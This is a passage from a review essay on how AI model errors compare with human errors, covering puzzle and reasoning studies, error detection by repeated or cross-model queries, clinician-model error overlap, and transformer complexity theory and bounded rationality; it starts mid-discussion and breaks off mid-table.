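The experiment may also have been too weak to detect subtler differences. On the 56 shared puzzles, the two best configurations produced only 112 and 128 rebuilt errors, compared with 221 and 206 for the other two. The classifiers counted operations but ignored how the program combined them. Some differences still appeared across all the models. Added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in 10% to 16% of their error programs, compared with about 5% of people's. People more often left out a single drawing or recolouring step.

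The choice of puzzles probably made the errors look more alike too. The comparison included only puzzles that both people and all four configurations had failed at least once. This prevents differences between puzzles from distorting the result, but it removes the puzzles most likely to show a non-human error, which are those that a model gets wrong and almost no person does.

The method failed to rebuild about half of the human errors and between 37% and 49% of the machine errors. It also probably misses rules that are more complicated than the correct one, because it can't add lines. The finding that errors come from simpler rules therefore partly reflects which errors the method can represent, although the control removes some of this bias.

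A program that matches an error also doesn't prove that the person followed its rule. The researchers found a median of two different matching programs per human error. When they tested the method on 148 artificial errors of known types, it identified the right type at most 76.4% of the time. The results are good evidence that many errors are systematic, but weaker evidence about the reasoning behind any particular error.

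### Do stronger models make more human-like errors?

If better models' errors are harder to tell from human ones, models may be becoming more human-like as they improve. Research on logical reasoning gives this idea some support. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on 383 problems designed to provoke mistakes that a psychological theory predicts people will make.

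According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the possibilities in a statement as candidate answers to a question. When they receive new information, they keep the possibility that seems to match it best and may discard the others too soon. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people agreed that Mary must have an ace. This doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if John has a queen and another player has a jack.

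Richardson and colleagues measured the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the theory's prediction. This share tended to be larger for models that rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was moderate (0.36). Reversing the order of the statements prevented many of the fallacies, and order has a similar influence on people.

A larger share of a model's errors can be human-like even if it doesn't make more human-like errors. If one model makes 200 errors and another makes 150, and 60 of each model's errors are human-like, the share rises from 30% to 40%. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's ranking and either its total number of human-like fallacies or its overall accuracy on these problems.

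An error counts as "human-like" here if the theory predicts it. The researchers did not give the 383 problems to people, and they chose only problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. The experiment therefore shows that stronger models' errors fit a theory of human reasoning somewhat better, which is indirect evidence that these errors resemble the ones people would make.

In an earlier study, *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) applied the same theory to a set of problems that included well-known psychological tests. Human-like fallacies rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. Most of the increase came between the first two models, and three models from one company are too few to establish a steady trend. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica suggest that models can learn human fallacies even from examples of good reasoning, because the theory attributes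 both to the same mental processes.

In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi gave seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, a set of classic problems on which people often show biases. When the models were wrong, their answers often differed from the usual human mistakes. The same model sometimes gave different answers when the researchers repeated a question.

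These results are more compatible than they seem. Human-like errors can make up a growing share of all errors and still be a minority. The studies also define human-like errors differently, one by a theory's predictions and the other by the mistakes people typically make on each classic problem. The models Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested are now several generations old, and the newest ones Richardson and colleagues tested date from early 2025, so neither study shows how the errors of the leading models of 2026 compare with people's.

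There is little evidence from image recognition that networks' errors are generally becoming more human-like. More accurate networks agreed with people more on silhouettes but not on most other images, and vision transformers combined high accuracy with unusual errors on moderately distorted images. Any convergence seems to depend on the task. It may be stronger in verbal reasoning because language models learn from text that people wrote.

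### Models that err like one another

Model errors can also differ from human errors by varying less. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 exam answers by high-school students with 224 answers by language models to the same 14 mathematics problems. The models ranged from weaker to stronger and were told to answer as students would.

Experts marked the errors in both sets, and the researchers converted each faulty passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, so researchers can measure how tightly the errors cluster. They used the silhouette score, which for a single error is

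$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance from the other errors in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. An error at a distance of 0.1 from its own cluster and 0.2 from the next scores 0.5. The average score was 0.518 for models and 0.334 for students. The models' errors formed many tight groups, while the students' were more spread out.

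The students' errors were also harder for another language model to predict. Mao and colleagues gave it the beginning of each faulty passage and recorded the highest probability it assigned to any token in the student's or model's next step. This probability averaged 0.33 for the models' errors and 0.11 for the students'. Rewriting the students' steps in a more standard style did not close the gap, so untidy presentation probably isn't the only cause.

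Part of the clustering may come from how the comparison was designed. The model answers came from a limited number of models, and a model that solves the same problem several times may repeat its mistake. The instruction to imitate a student may also have produced stock mistakes rather than the mistakes models would normally make. The comparison used only 14 problems from one type of exam, so the result might not apply to other kinds of mathematics.

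On images and grid puzzles, models agreed with each other more than with people. Geirhos and colleagues were surprised that networks with quite different designs made such similar errors. The highest kappa they found, 0.793, was between a network with 121 layers and one with 18. All the networks had learned from the same collection of photographs, which could explain the similarity. If so, the apparent difference between human and machine thinking may arise partly because the networks shared a training set, while each person learned from different experiences.

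### What decides the verdict

The choice of tasks can determine the result of a comparison. Convolutional networks look more human-like than vision transformers on moderately distorted images but less human-like on severely distorted ones. Problems chosen because a theory predicts a particular fallacy give models many chances to commit it and fewer to commit stranger ones. Averages can hide such effects. In the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, people and models had almost the same overall accuracy because their opposite weaknesses cancelled out.

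Time has an equally large influence on errors. GPT-OSS-120B has the same weights at every level of effort, but its errors were distinguishable from human errors at low and medium effort and barely distinguishable at high effort. A researcher who tested only one setting could have concluded that the model errs like people or that it doesn't, depending on the setting. People's errors also depend on time. As with the brief glimpses of adversarial images, people in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues might have made different errors if they had looked for longer than 200 milliseconds.

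Differences in tools and feedback also affect these comparisons. GPT-4 solved analogies with rearranged alphabets about as well as people once it could run code. In the grid puzzles, people had up to three attempts and learned after each one whether they were right, while the models answered each time without feedback. LeGris and colleagues therefore compared errors using only people's first attempts. This did not remove every difference, because people coloured cells on a screen while the models wrote rows of digits.

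Models may also have been trained on the test problems. Textbooks and articles explain classic psychology problems and the mistakes people usually make on them. A model can therefore give a memorized right answer, which hides an error it would make on a new problem, or repeat the well-known wrong answer, which then looks like a human bias. Richardson and colleagues reduced this risk by generating new problems about subjects such as imaginary alchemy. Murlidaran and Eckstein repeated part of their test with 100 images they had never put online, and the newer models' results were again close to people's.

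The grid puzzles are more likely to have been in the models' training data, because they have been public since 2019. Training on some of them would make those puzzles easier for the models but not for people. This could lower the correlation between people and models and raise the correlation among models, even if people and models would find new puzzles equally difficult. To test for this, researchers would need to give people and models unpublished puzzles of the same kind and check whether the gap remained.

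## Evidence from use: how people predict and catch machine errors

Someone who works with a fallible colleague learns roughly when to check their work. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that people cannot rely on this kind of experience with language models. People mostly err at the edge of what they know, make several mistakes on the same topic, and often admit that they are unsure. Models seem to make errors on any topic, and they sound just as confident when they are wrong. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats. Safeguards designed for human mistakes, such as rotating casino dealers before they tire, may therefore miss machine errors.

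The essay contains no measurements, but other researchers have measured much of what it describes. It acknowledges that some of the models' strange behavior also occurs in people. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers to an opinion poll.

### Do errors follow difficulty?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. The researchers also surveyed people about how hard they expected such questions to be.

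Accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, and the correlation was high almost everywhere. But the models also failed at questions that people find very easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard ones. In science, GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty, but this was an exception. A user who asks a model only easy questions will therefore see fewer errors but can't assume that every answer is correct.

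These models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole study with reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues published dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the models fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning models still failed at problems people find easy, including trivial versions of well-known puzzles. As with the altered riddles, many of these failures came from memorizing the originals.

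*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the closest newer test, found that as models reasoned for longer, which problems were hard for them matched human difficulty less closely. A simple classifier using a model's internal activity from before it began to answer predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. The errors therefore followed a pattern, but users couldn't see it. They couldn't rely on the length of the reasoning either, because GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them easily.

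Different models also make many of the same errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect to alter the correct answer. These changes led people and models to make similar mistakes. The models' mistakes were also highly consistent with one another, which independent random errors would not be.

### What people infer from a few answers

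Nobody can try a model on every question, so users generalise from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of these generalisations. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

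Their paper gives an example of how a better model can mislead its user. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic just as well, and also multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may use the first only for arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects. If the user asks the second model equally many questions on each subject, a third of its answers will be wrong, while all of the first model's answers will be right.

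To look for this effect in real models, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict how people would revise their estimates. They compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models, scoring each belief by

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's confidence that it will, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. A higher *α* represents a more cautious user. For someone who will use a model only when at least 50% confident, *α* is 1, and beliefs about GPT-4 scored highest. For someone who demands 99% confidence, *α* is 99, and beliefs about GPT-4 scored lowest.

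Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the difference at the 99% threshold is tiny. When scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scores 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca 7B, scores 0.392. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, these scores mostly reflect how much people would doubt a wrong answer. They imply that people would be roughly 60% confident, on average, about questions the model gets wrong, whichever of the eight models they use. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people overestimate models in general than that they overestimate better models more. It also relies on BERT's estimates of what people would believe.

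According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants were much better at this kind of prediction when another person had answered the questions. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, explains that people expect models to have human patterns of expertise, but models don't have them. Inexperience with models may also contribute, in which case people's predictions could improve as they use models more.

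### Wrong answers without a warning

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often models avoided a question, such as by refusing or producing text that didn't answer it. Avoidance had almost disappeared by GPT-4, and wrong answers had replaced much of it. Some of the early avoidance was unusable output, so the decline doesn't only reflect a loss of caution. Avoidance also hardly increased with difficulty, whereas someone who knows their limits would decline hard questions more often. This supports the claim that models up to GPT-4 make errors without showing signs of ignorance. The classifier in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* suggests that some newer models contain a usable warning of failure that doesn't appear in their answers.

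In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. The mostly non-expert participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard. They reliably caught errors only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple. The survey didn't include wrong answers written by people, so it can't show that machine errors are harder to catch than human ones.

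### Asking the same model again

Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. Few people would tolerate being questioned like this. The method works best when errors vary from one attempt to the next. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023) found that earlier models often changed their answers when the same prompt was repeated, but many errors in current models are more persistent.

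*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 260 tasks. In each task, the model was given a screenshot and an instruction and asked where to click. When a model chose a wrong point, a second call to the same model chose nearly the same point 64% to 83% of the time. GPT-6.1 missed 23 targets (about 9%), and a second call repeated 19 of those errors almost exactly. If its errors were random, the second call would have missed only about two of those 23 targets again.

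The researchers then flagged a task whenever two answers were more than a short distance apart on the screen:

| Model that chose the point | Second answer from | Errors caught | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | the same model | 17% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 | 61% | 14.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | the same model | 36% | 8.9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 | 71% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 | the same model | 27% | 9.6% |
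| Gemini 3.8 | Sonnet 5.5 | 52% | 21.5% |

A different model caught more errors than a second call to the same model, partly because it disagreed more often. Gemini flagged about 37 of GPT-6.1's tasks and caught 14 errors, while a second call to GPT-6.1 flagged 11 and caught 4. In both cases, a little over a third of the flags were real errors. At similar numbers of flags, the different model usually had a small advantage, but the researchers give no margins of error for it.

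Noticing an error is also easier than correcting it. On 600 further tasks, a vote among three calls to GPT-6.1 missed 76 targets and a vote among the three models missed 74. In 43 tasks, none of the three models had found the target, so no way of choosing among their answers could have helped. Having Gemini score and compare the candidate points reduced the misses to 56.

In the same study, models had to list every shape in a crowded image and state how many there were of each kind. GPT-6.1 wrote a perfect list for 20 of 50 images, but its stated counts were wrong for 19 of those 20. Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists, and its stated counts were wrong for all 39. A program that counts the entries in the list avoids these errors, so some safeguards designed for people, such as a bookkeeper's check of a total against the individual items, still work. Counting the entries helped much less with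 aerial photographs and document pages, because the models had left objects off the lists.

A model's approval of its own work can also be misleading, because the model can repeat a misconception when it checks its answer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether the result had it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also tended to reproduce more physician-confirmed medical mistakes. This is only an association in one clinical dataset, but it fits the clicking results.

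The errors are random in the sense that users often can't predict them from what people find difficult, but many of them recur when the same model receives the same input.

### Errors that a clinician and a model share

A second opinion is most useful when the two parties err on different cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, illustrate this with an invented hospital that reviews 1,000 cases. The clinician is wrong in 95 of them and the model in 75. How much they can achieve together depends on how many of those errors they share:

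| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Clinician's errors that the model gets right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95 | 1,000 |
| Chance (0.095 × 0.075) | 7 | 88 | 993 |
| The invented hospital | 15 | 80 | 985 |
| All of the model's errors | 75 | 20 | 925 |

If the model were wrong in the same 95 cases as the clinician, it would catch none of the clinician's errors. When their errors differ, someone still has to decide which answer to accept. A clinician who always followed the model would make 75 errors, compared with 95 for one who always ignored it. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a second clinician who works independently.

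Their paper contains no new data, but others have measured the overlap. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, the language models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two groups of physicians on 40 cases. Before the physicians saw the model's answers, only the model was right in 13 cases, and the model and both groups were wrong in four. There was no case in which most members of either group were right and the model was wrong, so these groups could not have corrected it. Seeing the model's answers did help the physicians, and the number of cases that only the model got right fell to four.

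Working together can also lead people and models to make the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which physicians who received incorrect suggestions from a model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI. Clinicians can also influence the model. In a sample of 58 cases from another trial, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first.

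They therefore propose that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's. Each hospital would also use its own cases to measure how often clinicians and the model err together, both before adopting a model and after every major update. For example, it might reject a model if these shared errors occur more than 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. By their own calculation, however, shared errors are too rare to measure precisely. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000.

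### What reports from users leave out

Much of the public evidence about machine errors consists of single incidents, such as chatbots advising people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza. People share these answers because they are strange. They are less likely to notice a plausible but wrong date, and so less likely to report it. These incidents can show that bizarre errors happen, but not how common they are or what share of a model's errors would look familiar. Even Zhou and colleagues, who used realistic prompts, did not know how often people write such prompts.

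A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot, change its hidden instructions or give it a search tool without telling users, so someone who tries to reproduce an error may be testing a different system. If the error is gone, the developer may have corrected only the famous example, as may have happened with counting the r's in "strawberry". Hospitals would face the same difficulty, and Amoei and colleagues expect repeated audits to be hardest where suppliers update their models often.

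## Theory: which limits cause the errors, and whether this is bounded rationality

A model's error counts as bounded rationality only if it follows from one of the model's limits, which differ from those of people. A model may make the same mistake every time it receives the same input without that mistake being rational.

### What limits people and what limits models

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that three limits shaped human intelligence. People have limited time to learn, limited computation (one brain of fixed capacity) and limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

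People must learn from few examples, so they need inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some conclusions before seeing much data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. Limited computation favours breaking a problem into parts, and limited communication favours language, teaching and institutions that pool what individuals have learned.

Griffiths illustrates limited computation with the Rubik's cube. Researchers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every position, but these solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and are easy for a brain to store.

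Machines can escape all three limits. GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud at 150 words a minute. Developers can also add processors or copy what one system has learned into another. Griffiths therefore expects AI systems that don't share the human limits to have a different "flavor" of intelligence. But language models have limits of their own:

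| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Less than a million hours of experience | Far more text than anyone could read, but the training objective is only to predict the next token |
| Computation | One brain, which can spend longer on a harder problem | A fixed amount per token, so a harder problem gets more only if the model writes more |
| Communication | Speech, writing and teaching | Exact copies of the weights |
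| Input units | Sounds and visible letters | Tokens, which can obscure letters and the place value of digits |
| Information at hand | A few items in working memory, plus any notes | Everything in the context window, the longest text the model can process at once |
| Learning during use | Continual | None, because the weights stay the same |

The models' limits interact. More computation requires more tokens, which fill the context window. The model loses any information that drops out of the window, because its weights have not stored it.

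### What a single pass cannot compute

Theorists have proved more about the fixed amount of computation per token than about any other limit. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once but has to wait for the layer before it. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in a single pass, assuming its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth can solve. A threshold circuit consists of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Constant depth means that the longest path from an input to the output doesn't lengthen as the input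 grows.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a model reads a list of swaps and has to say where each cup ends up. It could follow the swaps one at a time or combine them in pairs. Combining eight swaps in pairs gives four rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of layers. Theorists believe that no cleverer method avoids this, but they have not proved it.

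Under similar unproved assumptions, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer cannot, in a single pass, perfectly solve systems of linear equations or decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They attribute the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers efficient to train, and suggest that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

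### What writing out the steps adds

A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap can start the next pass from that result. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power a chain of such intermediate results adds, depending on its length. The middle column of the table below leaves out constant factors.

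| Steps for an input of *n* tokens | If *n* is 1,000 | What the steps add |
|---|---|---|
| log *n* | 10 | Little |
| *n* | 1,000 | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | Deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |

If the number of steps can be any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The results for longer chains assume a slightly modified transformer and don't account for the limited context window. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of a real window, which is too small for a million steps.

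He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *Ceiling of a Task*, using a problem much like the one with the cups. Small transformers had to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects. In theory, once the list is long enough, a single pass can do no better than guess among the 60 possible answers. Models that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Models that wrote nothing down solved only short lists, and adding layers let them solve longer ones.

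The researchers also erased the chains of open reasoning models on competition mathematics, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This result is weaker support for the theory, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems, and because any theory in which the chain contains useful work predicts a large fall.

### Why such proofs rarely predict a particular error

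The proofs apply only to inputs above some unspecified length. If each layer could carry out one round of combining swaps, 40 layers could handle about a trillion swaps. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a large model fails on a list of 50 swaps. It also rules out only perfect solutions, so a model might still be right on nearly every input.

A model may also fail to learn a solution that it could represent. Consider parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Parity is in TC⁰, so the limit on a single pass does not rule it out. However, the answer changes whenever any bit changes. Theorists measure this with average sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer, averaged over all inputs:

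$$as(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{number of bits whose change alters } f(x)\big]$$

On 101 bits, parity has a sensitivity of 101, compared with about 8 for majority, the task of deciding whether most of the bits are ones. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a task is highly sensitive to the input, a transformer's solution to it is also sensitive to the transformer's weights. Slightly changing the weights ruins the solution, which makes it hard to find in training.

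*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found this difference between parity and majority in practice. Small transformers learned majority and applied it to longer inputs, but failed to fit even their training examples of parity. Some theories correctly predict the failure on parity on the grounds that a transformer cannot represent a solution, but the failure in training suggests a different cause.

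Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with experiments and found that none explained the whole pattern. Five pretrained language models attempted 17 tasks without writing out any reasoning. The theory based on TC⁰ ruled out only two of the tasks. Every model failed both at the largest size tested, but every model also failed 13 of the 15 tasks the theory permitted, including binary addition. The most accurate theory was right about 12 of the 17 tasks, while predicting failure on every task would have been right about 15.

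Theories that account for learning can do better. C-RASP is a simple programming language in which information moves between positions only through counts, such as the number of ones so far. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers reliably extended a task to longer inputs if a C-RASP program could express it, and failed if none could. The experiments covered only regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Altabaa and colleagues found an exception in a task that requires looking up an item by its content. C-RASP cannot express this task, but small transformers learned it and extended it to longer inputs.

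Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, applied a similar theory to chains of thought. Under an idealised model of learning, they proved that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary can be guaranteed to extend its chains to longer problems only for problems in TC⁰. Training on short examples therefore cannot be relied on to teach the additional problems that a chain makes solvable in principle. The guarantee returns if each position gets its own label and the vocabulary grows with the problem. Such labels also improved results in experiments.

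The proofs therefore explain few of the errors that experimenters have found. A model can in principle add numbers or count letters in a single pass, and the reversal curse concerns which facts the weights store. Fixed computation per token matters most when a problem needs many dependent steps and the model has to answer immediately.

### Three causes of an error

Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures partly by scope, separating those that affect many tasks from those confined to one domain. Deciding whether an error is rational requires sorting by cause instead. There are three possibilities:

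- **A fit to training:** the behaviour is a good solution to the problem set by the training data and objective.
- **A design choice:** the error comes from something that developers could change, such as the tokenizer or the form of the answer.
- **A missed solution:** the same network could represent something better, but training did not find it.

Most of the errors have more than one cause. The table gives the main one on present evidence.

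| Error | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to reverse a stored fact | Fit to training | The reverse link doesn't help to predict text that gives the fact in one order |
| Using an irrelevant number | Fit to training | Most school problems need every number they contain |
| Looking for a trick in an altered riddle | Fit to training | Nearly all texts that look like riddles contain one |
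| Decoding "owl" as "own" | Fit to training | If the decoding is uncertain, the commoner word is the better guess |
| Misclassifying an adversarial image | Fit to training | Faint patterns help to classify ordinary images |
| Misaligning long numbers | Design choice | Regrouping the digits raised accuracy without changing the weights |
| Carrying wrongly in a sum | Design choice | The model has to write the first digit before it has worked out the carries |
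| Miscounting letters | Missed solution | A network could store the letter counts of every token and add them up |
| Decoding only common ciphers | Missed solution | One general rule would cover common and rare shifts |
| Making a mistake after a remark about cats | Missed solution | The model can solve the same problem without the remark |
| Losing to the ring trap in Go | Missed solution | Retraining taught the program particular shapes but not the general idea |

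Some of these assignments are uncertain. Even untrained networks are vulnerable to adversarial changes, so design contributes to those errors too. Separating the letters improved counting a little, so tokenization contributes to miscounting. The error in Go may originally have been a fit to training, because KataGo learned by playing against itself and may rarely have encountered the trap. Now that the developer has added examples of the trap, the error looks more like a missed solution, although nobody has shown that the same network could learn the general idea.

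Bounded optimality means running the best program that a machine can run in its environment. Only a fit to training can satisfy this. A missed solution cannot, because a better program exists for the same machine. For a design choice, the question is whether the developer chose well. Multi-letter tokens shorten the text a model has to process, which may be worth some spelling errors. Grouping digits from the left has no obvious benefit of this kind, and the same computer could run a system that groups them from the right.

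A network that fits its training well may still not run the best program it could, and nobody has proved that a large language model does. The small transformers tested by He and colleagues come closest to the strict definition. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy on long lists fell to the theoretical maximum for a single pass, so better weights would hardly have helped.

The reversal curse can be rational or irrational, depending on the goal. If the goal is to predict the training text, a network does equally well with or without the reverse link, so bounded optimality permits the error but doesn't require it. If the goal is to answer users' questions, the error is a missed solution, because the same network could do better if it were trained on both orders. The two goals differ in practice because developers want useful answers but train a model largely by having it predict text.

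### The case for one theory

Bounded optimality applies to any machine. Its definition fits a transformer and its training text as easily as a brain and its surroundings. Griffiths likewise treats the problems people face as a subset of those machines could face, and expects machines to resemble people when they have the same limits. One such machine is a space probe that has to act on its own with little power and a slow link to Earth.

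Psychologists already use rational metareasoning, the study of how an agent should choose its computations, which began in AI research. Griffiths uses it to explain why people's errors disappoint psychologists while the range of problems people can solve impresses computer scientists. Limited resources force people to use shortcuts, which cause errors, but also to become good at using those resources.

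The approach has also had some success with language models. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training task that models would do worse when the correct answer was improbable, and their experiments confirmed it. Simon explained behaviour in much the same way when he asked how plentiful food was around his imagined organism.

A researcher who is free to choose the constraints can explain almost any error after the fact. The explanation is more convincing if the researcher measures the constraints separately or predicts the error in advance, as McCoy and colleagues did.

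Another difficulty is that a standard model, unlike a person, cannot decide how long to think. Its developers and training have already fixed its trade-off between effort and accuracy. Reasoning models can vary the length of their chains of thought, but they don't always do it well. For example, GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them easily. However, Griffiths compares evolution to pretraining, and evolution may have fixed some human trade-offs too.

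### The case for limits of a different kind

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that the limits on people and models differ in kind, at least in strategic games. Teo splits a player's decision *y* into a textbook solution and a correction *δ*:

$$y_{human} = y_{strategic} + \delta \qquad\qquad y_{LLM} = y_{strategic}$$

On this view, *δ* results from limits on human computation. A person has to work out a move and falls short of the textbook solution, while a model avoids those limits by retrieving the solution from its training text. Teo expects models to deviate in unfamiliar games, but in a different pattern from people.

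Reasoning models do compute, but Teo argues that they face different limits from people. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. After ten steps the choice falls below 1, and the textbook solution is 0. People usually stop after one or two steps, which Teo attributes to limits such as working memory. A reasoning model can continue until it runs out of computing budget or context window.

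The evidence that Teo cites only partly supports this. Models do choose numbers closer to the textbook solution than people do in games of this type. But GPT-3.5 was further from the textbook solution than people were in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Brookins and DeBacker found that it cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Teo allows the baseline to vary from game to game, which could accommodate such results but makes the theory harder to test.

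The human correction may not come only from limited computation either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. The textbook responder accepts any positive amount, but people often reject offers below about 30%. They may understand that refusing costs them money and still prefer to punish an unfair offer. In the number game, Barak and Costa-Gomes found that people chose lower numbers when they played against language models. People seem able to reason further when they expect their opponents to do so.

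Teo proposes four tests to distinguish human deviations from those of models:

- whether the deviation varies with features of the game, such as the stakes or whether the player can identify the opponent
- whether it leans in the direction that a psychological mechanism, such as loss aversion, predicts
- whether a player's earlier moves influence later ones
- whether it stays stable when the researcher rewords the game

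Teo proposes these tests but reports no results from them. Even if they succeeded, they would apply only to strategic games and leave open whether errors with tokens, images or stored facts come from a different kind of limit.

### When a difference in limits becomes a difference in kind

People differ from each other in memory and speed, so different limits alone don't make neural networks' bounded rationality a distinct form. A more useful test is to give networks or people more or less of a resource that both rely on. If the errors of one then resemble the other's, the difference is one of degree.

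Some errors seem to pass this test. People are more likely to make the network's mistake when they see an altered image only briefly, and GPT-OSS's errors on grid puzzles became harder to tell from human ones when it could reason for longer. Other errors hardly change. KataGo still fell into the ring trap with ten million steps of search, and a shortage of time would not make a person better at adding 60-digit numbers than 59-digit ones. Printing the digits in groups might, but that would change the form of the input rather than the amount of a resource.

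Fixed weights are a stronger candidate for a difference in kind, because a person would remember a trap from one game to the next, and extra computation doesn't help a model do so. But some people with amnesia can't form lasting new memories either, and a system that updated its weights during use would no longer have this limit.

The same theory can cover people and models even if some of their limits differ in kind, because we can put the model's own constraints into the theory to explain errors that fit the training problem.

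## Whether one scale of rationality can rank people and AI systems

A single theory of bounded rationality could explain the errors of both people and models without showing which are more rational. Ranking people and models also requires a common norm for judging answers, a set of tasks, and weights for combining the scores.

### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose a person and an AI system take two tests and get these scores:

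| | Reworded puzzles | Long deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| System | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If the puzzles have a weight of *w* and the deductions have the rest, the totals are

$$\text{person} = 0.95w + 0.40(1-w) \qquad \text{system} = 0.70w + 0.90(1-w)$$

The two totals are equal when *w* is two thirds, and the ranking flips at that point:

| Weight on puzzles | Person | System |
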